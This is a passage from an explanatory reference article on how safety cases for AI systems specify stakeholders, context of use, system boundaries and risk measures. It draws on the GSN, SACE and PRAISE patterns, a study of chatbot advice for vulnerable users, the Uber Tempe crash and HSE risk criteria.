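# Specifying stakeholders, scope, context of use and impacts in safety assurance for AI systems

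## What does a safety case have to state before it can argue that a system is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, railways, military aircraft and, more recently, driverless cars and other systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). In many industries a regulator reads the case before deciding whether the system may operate. The argument consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the vehicle stops within 20 metres from 50 km/h". The evidence includes test results, calculations and inspection records. It supports the most detailed claims, which support broader ones, up to a single claim that the system as a whole is acceptably safe.

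That top claim is vague. Before anyone can support it, someone must settle what counts as the system, where and how people will use it, whom it could harm and how, how much risk is acceptable, and who decides that. The specification records these choices, and the whole case depends on it.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. A fire in 1957 at Windscale, a plutonium production site, led to the first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate in 1959 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) date the first adoption of safety cases to 1965, when the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the earlier law. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires licence holders under that Act to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that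 may affect safety. The idea was that the regulator sets the goal and the operator, who knows the plant best, shows how the plant meets it. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Habli and colleagues concede that these industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

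Driverless vehicles are a large new field for safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must file a documented case of claims, arguments and evidence that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

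### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage to someone or something. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate. The wrong rate is the hazard and the patient's injury is the harm. The risk depends on the drug, the patient and how often the pump goes wrong. Hazards can also occur when nothing has broken. Safety engineers long assumed that a system working as intended was safe, but with autonomous systems they have to check.

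Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, uses these terms to define AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because the definition concerns use, it depends on context, which Habli divides into five layers: other software, hardware such as a hospital scanner, the physical surroundings, the people who deal with the system, and the social and political setting, such as a staff shortage that may lead an employer to rely on AI. AI can cause harm directly, as when it steers a car, or indirectly, as when it advises a doctor who then decides.

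Harm in this field has traditionally meant physical injury and then damage to property, with psychological and environmental damage added later. Some writers would add discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Habli is not much concerned whether these are classed under "safety" or "responsible AI", as long as developers consider them systematically and include them in the safety work where they causally affect safety. Intent matters too. Malicious harm is a security matter, and a surgeon's incision is deliberate harm that the expected benefit may justify.

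Habli treats acceptability in this definition as a social notion that raises two questions, "to whom and given what else", and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer them. Nobody can be certain that unacceptable risk is absent, so a claim of safety always comes with some degree of confidence, and a safety case sets out the grounds for that confidence. Habli observes that the usual answer to whether an AI system is safe is "it depends", and the definition at least lists what it depends on.

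### One robot, two buildings

The claim "the system is safe" is neither true nor false until someone specifies where the system will be used and whom it could harm. McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot that could work in a factory or in a care home. In the factory, the robot would probably endanger mainly the workers who maintain it, so the key safeguard may be a way for them to turn off its autonomy before they start work and restore it from a safe distance. In the care home, the robot may work in close contact with frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it applies when touching someone and close attention to the integrity of its control software.

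Although the robot is the same in both buildings, proving that the factory lock-out never fails would not show whether the robot is safe while helping a resident out of a chair, because its autonomy has to be on for that task.

The use, setting and protected people all change in this example, but a change in just one of them can be enough to invalidate a safety argument. If the care home and its residents stay the same but the task changes from carrying trays to lifting people, a force limit low enough to make tray-carrying harmless may be too low to hold a person's weight.

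### How the diagrams record context

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A goal holds a claim, a strategy explains how several smaller claims add up to a larger one, and a solution points to an item of evidence. Context gives the information or definitions a reader needs to interpret a claim, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. In one of the standard's examples, the strategy is to argue from the elimination of all hazards, on the assumption that engineers have identified all the credible ones. The strategy fails if they missed one, even if they eliminated all the others.

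The Safety-Critical Systems Club states that "claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context". In a GSN diagram, a context entry limits the scope of the claim it is attached to and of everything beneath that claim, and the author does not repeat it further down. Assumptions carry down in the same way, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that how a context entry alters the meaning of a claim remains largely informal. Two readers can therefore accept the same diagram and disagree about what it covers. The GSN standard also states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

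*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) recommends that the context describe the system, its environment and its intended use. Two published GSN patterns go into more detail. These are argument templates with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system.

### The top of the SACE pattern

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies to systems that can make decisions without direct human control. Its top goal, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This goal has two context entries, Ca, which describes the system, and Cb, which defines "sufficiently safe".

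Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition exists for Cb and leave finding one outside their guidance, though they explain why it is hard. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from its conventional equivalent, so comparing the two directly may be a poor test. Autonomy also brings new risks that someone has to weigh against its benefits, and raises ethical questions that any definition must take into account.

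The argument splits below G0 into two goals. G1 is that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and G7 is that it remains safe outside it, whether the exit was planned, with a human operator taking over, or unplanned. Entry C1, beside G1, defines the operating context through the system's autonomous capabilities, a set of operating scenarios and an operational domain model, which explicitly describes the conditions within which the developer claims safe operation. SACE includes a full procedure for writing all three. A black square on the diagram marks that the author must also argue, with evidence, that the context as defined in C1 is good enough to support safe operation. Entry C2, one step further down, lists the hazardous scenarios and must be justified in the same way.

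### The top of the PRAISE pattern

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, apply the notation to a broader claim. Their pattern, PRAISE, produces an assurance case, which is the same kind of argument as a safety case but can concern any property, in this instance ethical acceptability. The top goal is that it will be ethically acceptable to use the system for its intended purpose in its intended context. Five context entries pin down the words in that sentence, and Porter and colleagues sketch each one for an imagined robo-taxi service:

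- Acceptable (HC1): no affected stakeholder has reasonable grounds for rejecting the choice to put the system into use in that context. A stakeholder is any person or group that affects the system or is affected by it.
- Intended purpose (HC2): carrying passengers within a specified operational design domain, the vehicle industry's name for an operational domain model.
- Usage (HC3): trips from the city's main railway station to places inside an area five miles wide.
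- System (HC4): a vehicle that senses, understands, decides and acts in a loop, the computing techniques behind it, and its degree of autonomy, which lets it finish a trip without a human driver stepping in.
- Intended context (HC5): what matters about the area and the people in it, how much traffic and how many pedestrians are usual there, and where the domain ends.

Under HC1, an actual objection defeats the claim only if it is reasonable, since anyone can object to anything. Porter and colleagues put "use" rather than "design" in the top goal because "use" covers both a system that its makers built unethically and a well-built system that its users misuse.

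### Six things to fix

The two templates overlap but differ in what they cover. SACE has no top-level entry for the people at risk. PRAISE mentions affected stakeholders in its first entry but identifies them only in later parts of the argument, where the robo-taxi's possible beneficiaries include passengers, pedestrians, the manufacturer and the city council. Neither template has a top-level entry for how to count harm, although it would be hard to define "sufficiently safe" without deciding this. Together, the templates imply six elements that a specification must define.

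| Element | What it settles | In SACE | In PRAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Who could suffer harm or gain, and whom the claim covers | No top-level entry | Mentioned in HC1, identified lower down |
| Measure of risk | Whether harm counts person by person or across a population | Left to Cb | No top-level entry |
| Context of use | Purpose, users, tasks and surroundings | C1 | HC2, HC3, HC5 |
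| System boundary | What the case assures and what it only relies on | Ca | HC4 |
| Impacts | The effects the system could have, harmful or beneficial | C2 (hazardous scenarios) | Benefits and risks, lower down |
| Values | Whose judgement decides what is acceptable | Cb, taken as given | HC1 |

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Validity does not protect against a bad specification, because the specification determines what the conclusion means. In a GSN diagram, context stated at one goal also applies to the goals below it without being repeated, so a reviewer can check every step of a branch without seeing the mistake.

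Even if every test of the care-home robot is honest and every inference is sound, its safety case can leave out people or conditions that matter. If the developer lists residents and staff as the people at risk but forgets visiting grandchildren, the case proves only that the robot is safe for adults. If the context of use describes lifts on dry bedroom floors and the home then uses the robot in wet bathrooms, the case establishes nothing about its safety there.

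A less obvious problem arises when the system boundary leaves out people on whom safety depends. A case might cover the robot and its software but rely on a carer standing within reach of the stop button. Its conclusion then applies only to a robot with an attentive carer beside it, and not to the same home at three in the morning, when one person is on duty for two floors.

An incomplete list of impacts has a similar effect. If the developer considered only crushing, falls and electric shock, the case may support a true claim about bodily injury without addressing psychological harm, such as the robot frightening a resident with dementia every morning.

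Whether the robot makes the home safer can depend on whether risk is measured in total or for each person. Total injuries might drop by a third because carers no longer hurt their backs, even though the two residents whom the robot lifts most often face a higher chance of a fracture than before.

A wrong choice of values is probably the hardest of these errors to spot, because it can look like a plain number. The operator might define "acceptable" as no more injuries than human carers cause, but residents may not agree that a machine's mistakes deserve the same tolerance as a person's. Hawkins and colleagues raise this difficulty with direct comparison. Similarly, governments chose the UN benchmark that driverless vehicles be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that phrase alone doesn't settle whether fewer deaths overall could make up for a greater risk to cyclists.

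## Who is the system meant to be safe for?

People can be stakeholders in an AI system without owning it, using it or knowing that it exists. Examples include pedestrians near a driverless car and job applicants whose applications are sorted by software. The safety case has to name these groups, because its author will look for harms, collect evidence and argue about acceptable risk only for the groups it names.

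### Roles in a robo-taxi service

When safety engineers list a system's stakeholders, it helps to record each group's role. Beneficiaries gain from the system's use, risk-bearers face possible harm from it, and decision-makers have a say in whether and how it goes into service. Porter and colleagues, in their PRAISE pattern for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, also identify a subset of risk-bearers they call "autonomy risk-bearers". The system may constrain these people's autonomy, meaning their ability to live and act according to their own reasons. Most of them are near the system when it operates, though some are workers who help to produce it.

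A system can constrain people's autonomy without hurting anyone. It might nudge or mislead them, act for reasons they would not endorse, or give them no way to stop it. Porter and colleagues give an example of a lone passenger at night who would not want the robo-taxi to pick up a drunken stag party on the way.

In their imagined city service, Porter and colleagues name six groups as possible beneficiaries. They name the same six, plus local taxi drivers, as possible risk-bearers.

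| Group | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Autonomy at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Yes |
| Others in the area (pedestrians, residents, taxi drivers) | Safer streets and cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy to the vehicle's cameras; for taxi drivers, loss of work | Yes |
| Workers who develop or run the service | Economic benefits | Exploitation in the supply chain | Yes, if directly affected |
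| Developer or manufacturer | Mainly financial | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Not listed |
| Operator | Mainly financial | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Not listed |
| City council | Efficiency and lower costs | Listed as a risk-bearer, but with no specific harm | Not listed |

Most groups hold at least two roles, and one person's roles can conflict. A pedestrian might be safer overall because the robo-taxis drive carefully, but less safe than other pedestrians if the developer trained the vision software on pictures of people who look different from that pedestrian. Taxi drivers are listed only as risk-bearers, although they share a row with pedestrians and residents who may benefit. Listing the roles separately shows these combinations, some of which Porter and colleagues consider unfair.

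Porter and colleagues do not list the decision-makers, but they give them duties. If pedestrians gain little from the service, for example, the decision-makers would have to increase the benefit or compensate them. In this service the decision-makers would presumably be the developer, the operator and the council, all of which stand to save or make money. A list of the six stakeholders would not show that pedestrians have the least say.

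It is also unclear where the list should end. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should reach back to the people who mine the minerals, make the computer chips and label the training images, and forward to people in ten years' time or to future generations. They leave the question open, but warn that a narrower scope, though easier to manage, can become "wilful myopia". The author of a safety case for one fleet of taxis cannot say much about conditions in a mine, but can still record that the case excludes miners and why, so that a reviewer can dispute the exclusion.

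### People who never use the system

Whether a car counts as safe depends on whom the safety standard protects. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) use this example in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a November 2024 meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University. A standard for car makers may deal mainly with the driver's safety. It may also cover passengers with particular needs, such as small children or people with disabilities, or add requirements to protect pedestrians. These aims can conflict, because a large vehicle that appeals to buyers may put other road users at greater risk. If the standard covers only the people inside, the manufacturer can truthfully call such a car safe. François and colleagues also ask whether air pollution is a matter of car safety, which would make anyone who lives beside a busy road a stakeholder.

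Some argue that discussions of AI safety focus too much on direct users and people who view a system's output, and too little on the people whose lives its decisions affect. Their examples include software that decides who qualifies for welfare benefits, and faulty machine translation at borders. An asylum seeker may be harmed by a bad translation without having chosen the software or being able to check its output.

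Published lists of stakeholders treat such people very differently. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, describe a platform for checking AI systems against ethical requirements and name seven groups:

- suppliers of the AI system
- the suppliers' administrators
- regulators
- administrators of the assurance platform
- validators, who check the supplier's evidence
- users, who rely on the AI system to inform their decisions
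- visitors and the general public

Zhou and Chen then leave the public and both groups of administrators out of their dependency model, a diagram of each stakeholder's goals and how the stakeholders depend on one another. The omission matters because later steps derive possible losses from those goals. The public's role is to read the assurance case, understand how the system works and assess the remaining risks.

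The paper's case study concerns software that shortlists people for jobs. The user is presumably the recruiter, who relies on the shortlist to make a decision. Rejected applicants arguably have the most to lose, but they have no stakeholder group of their own. The only group that includes them is the general public, whose members may inspect the assurance case but whose goals are not part of the model.

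*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives affected people their own role. Its framework is for outside experts who assess an AI system by interviewing the people involved and examining documents, data and models. The framework has six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. Impacted communities are the people the system affects directly or indirectly, and their advocates and representatives.

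Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems but interviewed nobody from an impacted community. For a private firm's document-tagging tool, they spoke to four employees who had led, designed, developed or deployed it. For a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, they spoke to seven people, including three end-users. One end-user, who knew people in need of housing first-hand, doubted that they would understand the interview questions "at all". Kim and colleagues suggest interviewing impacted communities in future work. So far, there is little evidence that assessors can get useful answers from these groups with the present questions.

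A review can also include fewer viewpoints than its list of roles suggests. In the housing project, three of the seven interviewees each served as designer, developer and deployer. The document-tagging trial included no end-users, and the firm had not consulted them enough at the start either. A designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use.

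None of the three lists is enough on its own. PRAISE's robo-taxi groups include people in the street but not regulators or the emergency crews who might have to move a stalled vehicle. Zhou and Chen include regulators and validators but leave out people subject to the AI system's decisions. Kim and colleagues' list follows the system's development from planning to use, and some of the experts they consulted wanted to add "integrators" for cases where a company builds on another firm's model. The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. A safety case has to list everyone who could get hurt, which isn't necessary when listing people to interview or people who sign off evidence.

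### How finely to divide a group

Even a complete list can be too coarse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area. Its operational domain model has to include people, but a single entry for "people" may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, so the model needs an entry for each. A small child can be hidden by a bench that wouldn't hide a standing adult, and is more likely to run after a ball.

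Hawkins and colleagues warn that too many divisions can make analysis intractable, because engineers have to consider combinations of features. Ten features with two variants each give 1,024 combinations, and with three variants each they give 59,049.

A sensible rule is to divide a group when a difference between its members would change what could go wrong, how badly it would hurt them, or which safeguard would work. The shuttle's developer therefore needs a separate entry for wheelchair users if the sensors recognise them less reliably or if they cannot move aside as quickly. Clothing colour would also matter if a test showed that the cameras miss dark coats at dusk. Because the right divisions depend partly on the technology, Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to revisit the level of detail as they learn more.

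A shuttle bus can detect some of these differences, but a chatbot that gives advice may have no information about whether the user has savings, a chronic illness or anyone to turn to.

### The same advice for different people

Advice to pay off a credit card as fast as possible may suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences in circumstances affect the safety of advice from language models. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance, then used language models to pick out the requests for advice and turn them into general questions. They kept six questions for each of eight themes, which included debt management and home ownership. None of the questions revealed anything about the person asking.

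The researchers then recruited people who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice, and asked them to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They considered each client's money, social support, health, and access to resources such as technical skills. A highly vulnerable client had problems in several of these areas that made one another worse. Each profile contained 14 facts, and the researchers kept three profiles for each level in each theme.

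Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions. A fourth model, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the same answers for a generic user and for the users in the profiles, so a consistent difference in scores had to come from the information o3 was given about the user.

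Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With a profile, they scored between 5 and 6 for users of low vulnerability. For users of medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same for financial advice but dropped to about 4 for health advice. For highly vulnerable users, it dropped to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") across both subjects and all three models.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether the model gives safer advice when users mention their circumstances, as real users might. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, chosen using two rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention them. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health themes and 3.75 for financial ones,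 and the choice of ranking made no significant difference. With the added facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below the score that the judge gave without a profile.

The study's main weakness is the judge. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody compared its ratings with those of doctors or financial advisers. A judge given a long list of misfortunes might mark down almost any answer, however sensible. The researchers say the exact scores depend on the judge, its instructions and the scale, and they put more weight on the direction of the effect, which was the same for all three models in both subjects. But the same judge produced all the scores, so this consistency cannot show that its ratings were right.

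The conversations were also artificial. Each consisted of a single question and answer, whereas in real use a chatbot might ask about the user's income or remember it from an earlier chat. The clients were imaginary, and nobody acted on the advice. The study therefore suggests only that a rating for a generic user may be a poor guide to the risk for a vulnerable one. It does not show how often vulnerable users come to harm.

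That is still enough to affect how a developer should write the safety claim. Suppose 80 per cent of users have low vulnerability and an average score of 5.5, 15 per cent have medium vulnerability and a score of 4, and 5 per cent have high vulnerability and a score of 3. The overall average would be 5.15, comfortably "safe", even though the judge rated the advice given to one user in twenty as somewhat unsafe. A developer who lists these users separately has to provide evidence for each group. Tests of this kind have started to appear. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark that takes the user's profile into account, and used it to assess 18 widely used language models.

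### A pedestrian where the design did not expect one

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, the car was driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator behind the wheel. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away.

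The software tracked the pedestrian until the crash but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. It first classified her as a vehicle (Fortune, 2019) and then kept changing the classification. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, even to reduce the impact, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

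NTSB investigators attributed the software's error to the absence of a crosswalk. Their *Vehicle Automation Report* said that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019).

Uber's engineers had allowed for pedestrians but not for those who cross in the wrong place, much as the shuttle's developer might allow for people but overlook children. The difference that mattered in Tempe was where and how someone crossed the road.

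Developers should plan for people who break the law, because people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and breaking a traffic rule does not make them any less vulnerable to a car. Herzberg's crossing violated Arizona law, and the NTSB thought that drugs might have impaired her perception and judgement, but it still treated the danger as foreseeable. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify a pedestrian crossing mid-block and predict her path.

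A better list of stakeholders might not have saved her. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Still, listing people who cross mid-block would have given the engineers a reason to test that situation and to decide what should protect those people if the software failed to recognise them.

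### Users the provider did not intend

A system's intended users are the people the provider designs and offers it for. Its actual users may include many others, especially if anyone with a phone can sign up.

Character.AI, for example, is a service on which people talk to AI characters. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, gives the minimum age for an account as 16 but points out that the service only asks users for their date of birth, so younger children could easily join by lying. Hwb also cites Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, which found that AI companions pose unacceptable risks to children and said nobody under 18 should use them. The age limit therefore made 16- and 17-year-olds intended users despite that assessment.

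In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer, a teenage user, sued Character.AI for his wrongful death. On the same day the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families sued over the following year. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a system to check users' ages, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it would limit minors' chats to two hours a day, and lower the limit as the deadline approached.

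Once a provider knows that children are using its product, a safety case that covers only adults is incomplete. A lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, but the provider can find out that children are using the product without waiting for a verdict. It can then add minors to the people the case covers and gather evidence that the system is safe for them, or it can keep minors out, as Character.AI chose to do with open-ended chats, and show that the restriction works.

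When a developer bans minors, its age check becomes a safety measure that needs its own evidence. As soon as Character.AI announced its age limit, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. If 100,000 minors tried to get in and the check stopped 95 per cent of them, 5,000 would still be using a product whose safety evidence covered only adults. The developer would still have to list them as risk-bearers and consider what else protects them.

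## Is the risk judged for each person or for the whole population?

After listing the people a system could harm, a developer has to choose how to measure the risk. The developer can estimate how likely the system is to kill a particular person in a year, how many people it will probably kill in total, or how likely it is to kill many people at once. A system can look safe by one measure and dangerous by another. The examples below count deaths, as most regulators' limits do, but the same arithmetic works for injuries.

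### Three measures of risk

Individual risk is the chance that one particular person comes to harm in a given period, usually a year. Engineers list the events that could kill that person and add up their contributions:

Individual risk = sum over all events of (events per year × chance that the event kills this person)

Collective risk is the total harm expected across everyone exposed:

Collective risk = sum over all events of (events per year × average deaths per event)

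Adding together the individual risks of everyone exposed gives the same total, which engineers often call the potential loss of life.

Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people at once. It needs a curve, because "many" could mean ten or ten thousand:

F(N) = total yearly frequency of all events that kill N or more people

An F-N curve plots F against N. Suppose a chemical plant can have three kinds of accident. The smallest kills 1 person and happens once in 10 years, a larger one kills 10 and happens once in 1,000 years, and the largest kills 100 and happens once in 100,000 years. The curve starts at 0.10101 a year for one or more deaths, drops to 0.00101 for ten or more, and ends at 0.00001 for a hundred. The plant's collective risk is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.111 deaths a year. The smallest accident accounts for 90 per cent of that total, so the total shows very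 little about the largest.

Even specialists misuse these terms. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe mistakes they have met as consultants to hazardous industries. The limit on each person's risk stays the same however many others are exposed, but some engineers reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. Others compare the risk from a single type of accident with a limit meant for all the hazards a person faces. A robo-taxi developer would make this mistake if it compared only the risk from braking failures with the limit and ignored steering failures and failures to detect pedestrians. Stanley and colleagues use "societal risk" for the expected number of deaths, which this reference calls collective risk, so a safety case should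 state the formula as well as the name.

Engineers rarely calculate individual risk for a real, named person. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, explained its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The document recommends using a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, and usually constructing at least one for each exposed group. The hypothetical worker stays in the job for the whole period, so an employer can't make a dangerous job look safe by regularly replacing the workers who do it. The invented clients that Kempermann and colleagues used to test chatbots are comparable, since each represents a group of users in similar circumstances.

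### The British limits

HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the broadly acceptable region, it usually asks for no further action unless reasonably practicable measures are available. The tolerable region lies between these two. People accept a risk there for the sake of the benefits, as long as the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

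| What HSE measures | Boundary, per year | What the boundary means |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this, for all but exceptional groups |
| Risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Risk of death for either | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

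HSE first suggested the limits for workers and the public in its guidance on nuclear power stations. The figure for 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island, where people live close to large industrial installations and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE states that the 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also calls all these figures guidelines that may need adapting. A developer who uses them for a driverless taxi or a chatbot therefore has to argue that they are appropriate.

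The figures are old but still in use. HSE says on its website that the framework and its principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them, though the framework isn't guidance for the companies HSE regulates. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its related guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles. The nuclear regulator, ONR, describes its own later guidance as reinforcing the framework.

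A single point for 50 deaths leaves open what the limit should be for 10 or 500. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, set limits for other death tolls by drawing a line through that point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The limit is then 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people and 1 in 50,000 a year for those that kill 500 or more. The guidance also noted that Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk.

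The individual limits are usually easy to meet. HSE says they "rarely bite", and the death rate for construction workers in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. The risk to the public from gas was lower still, at 1 in 1,510,000 a year averaged over the population of Great Britain. That is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, yet HSE stepped up enforcement because some landlords skipped the safety checks on gas heaters and put their tenants at a greater risk, which the national average did not reflect.

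### Two deaths a year, counted three ways

Suppose a city's robo-taxi service exposes 200,000 people to some danger, and its engineers expect it to kill 2 of them a year. The average individual risk is then 1 in 100,000 a year. The three versions of the service below have this same average, but differ in how the deaths occur and who is likely to die.

| Version of the service | Expected deaths a year | Average individual risk | Highest individual risk | Frequency of an event that kills 50 |
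|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents, risk spread evenly | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Negligible |
| One shared failure, risk spread evenly | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25 years |
| Separate accidents, a tenth of people bear 80% of the risk | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,500 | Negligible |

Under HSE's limits for individual risk, an average risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is tolerable if the operator can't reasonably reduce it further. That is a tenth of the limit for the public and ten times the broadly acceptable level. HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, where it generally advises against any significant development that would expose residents to a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 a year. It reasons that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing site safer. A robo-taxi service that hasn't opened is arguably more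 like the unbuilt houses than the existing site.

If the service averages 2 deaths a year and they all come from one shared failure that kills 50 people at a time, that failure happens once every 25 years on average. HSE's limit for an accident of that size is once in 5,000 years, so the failure happens 200 times as often as the limit allows. Neither the expected number of deaths nor anyone's individual risk shows this.

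In the uneven version, 20,000 people bear 80 per cent of the risk. Their group would have 1.6 expected deaths a year, an individual risk of 1 in 12,500. The other 180,000 people would have 0.4 expected deaths a year, or 1 in 450,000, so a person in the smaller group faces 36 times the risk of a person in the larger one. Both groups are within HSE's limit for the public. If expected deaths rose from 2 to 2.5 a year with the same split, the smaller group would reach that limit, even though the average risk would be only 1 in 80,000. Whether such a split would be fair, even within the limits, is a question of values.

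Individual risk is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't depend on the number of people exposed. If the service spread to 20 million people at the same 1 in 100,000, nobody's individual risk would change, but the expected deaths would rise from 2 to 200 a year. The expected number of deaths alone doesn't show how much risk each person bears. Two deaths a year among 2,000 people would be a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, ten times HSE's limit for the public.

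The measures also serve different purposes. HSE links limits on individual risk to equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Expected deaths are more useful for deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so a measure that saved one life a year would be worth about £1 million a year. An operator who used only this calculation could leave a few people in great danger because protecting them was expensive.

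It is less clear whether 50 deaths in one accident are worse than 50 separate deaths. In 2001 HSE gave extra weight to consequences likely to cause public concern, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. In later guidance for chemical sites, HSE reported that research had questioned mathematically weighting large accidents more heavily, and told inspectors to use expected deaths instead. On that view, the even version with separate accidents and the version with one shared failure are equally bad.

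Even someone who accepts that view has a practical reason to distinguish them, because separate accidents provide evidence as they occur. An operator who expected two deaths a year but saw four or five every year would soon suspect that the estimate was wrong. If the only danger is a failure that happens once in 25 years, the first five years have about an 82 per cent chance of passing without a death. No operating record could show that the failure happens less than once in 5,000 years, so the safety case would have to rely on design features such as independent braking that still works when the main software fails.

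There may also be a legal reason to consider both individual and societal risk. Stanley and colleagues cite a British technical advisory group's conclusion that a company may fail to show it has met its safety duties if it ignores societal risk when an accident could harm several people. The same applies if it considers only societal risk when an accident would disproportionately affect one person.

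### One fault in every copy

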